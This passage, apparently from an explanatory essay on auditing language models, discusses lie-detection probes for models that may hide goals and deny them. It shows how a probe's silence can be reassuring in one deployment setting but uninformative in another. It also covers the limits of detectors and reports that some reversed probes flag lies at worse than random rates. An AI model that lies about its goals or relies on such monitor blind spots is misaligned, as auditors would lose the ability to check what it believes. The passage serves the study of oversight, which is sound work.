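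Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a goal. If the probe doesn't flag a denial, that chance falls to 0.7% in the business setting but stays at 10% in the free setting. An auditor who didn't know that the customer's plan mattered could easily test only the free setting and conclude that the model was safe.

Cooney and colleagues describe a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors will be one useful tool among several in an audit. The strong hope, which they consider far out of reach for now, is that detectors will justify confident claims about what a model believes. The builders of a monitor can responsibly publish a catch rate for each kind of lie they tested, along with the model, the setting and the combined rate of false alarms. They should list the catch rate for every other kind as unknown, because it could be lower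 than the rate from flagging answers at random, as EleutherAI's reversed probes show.
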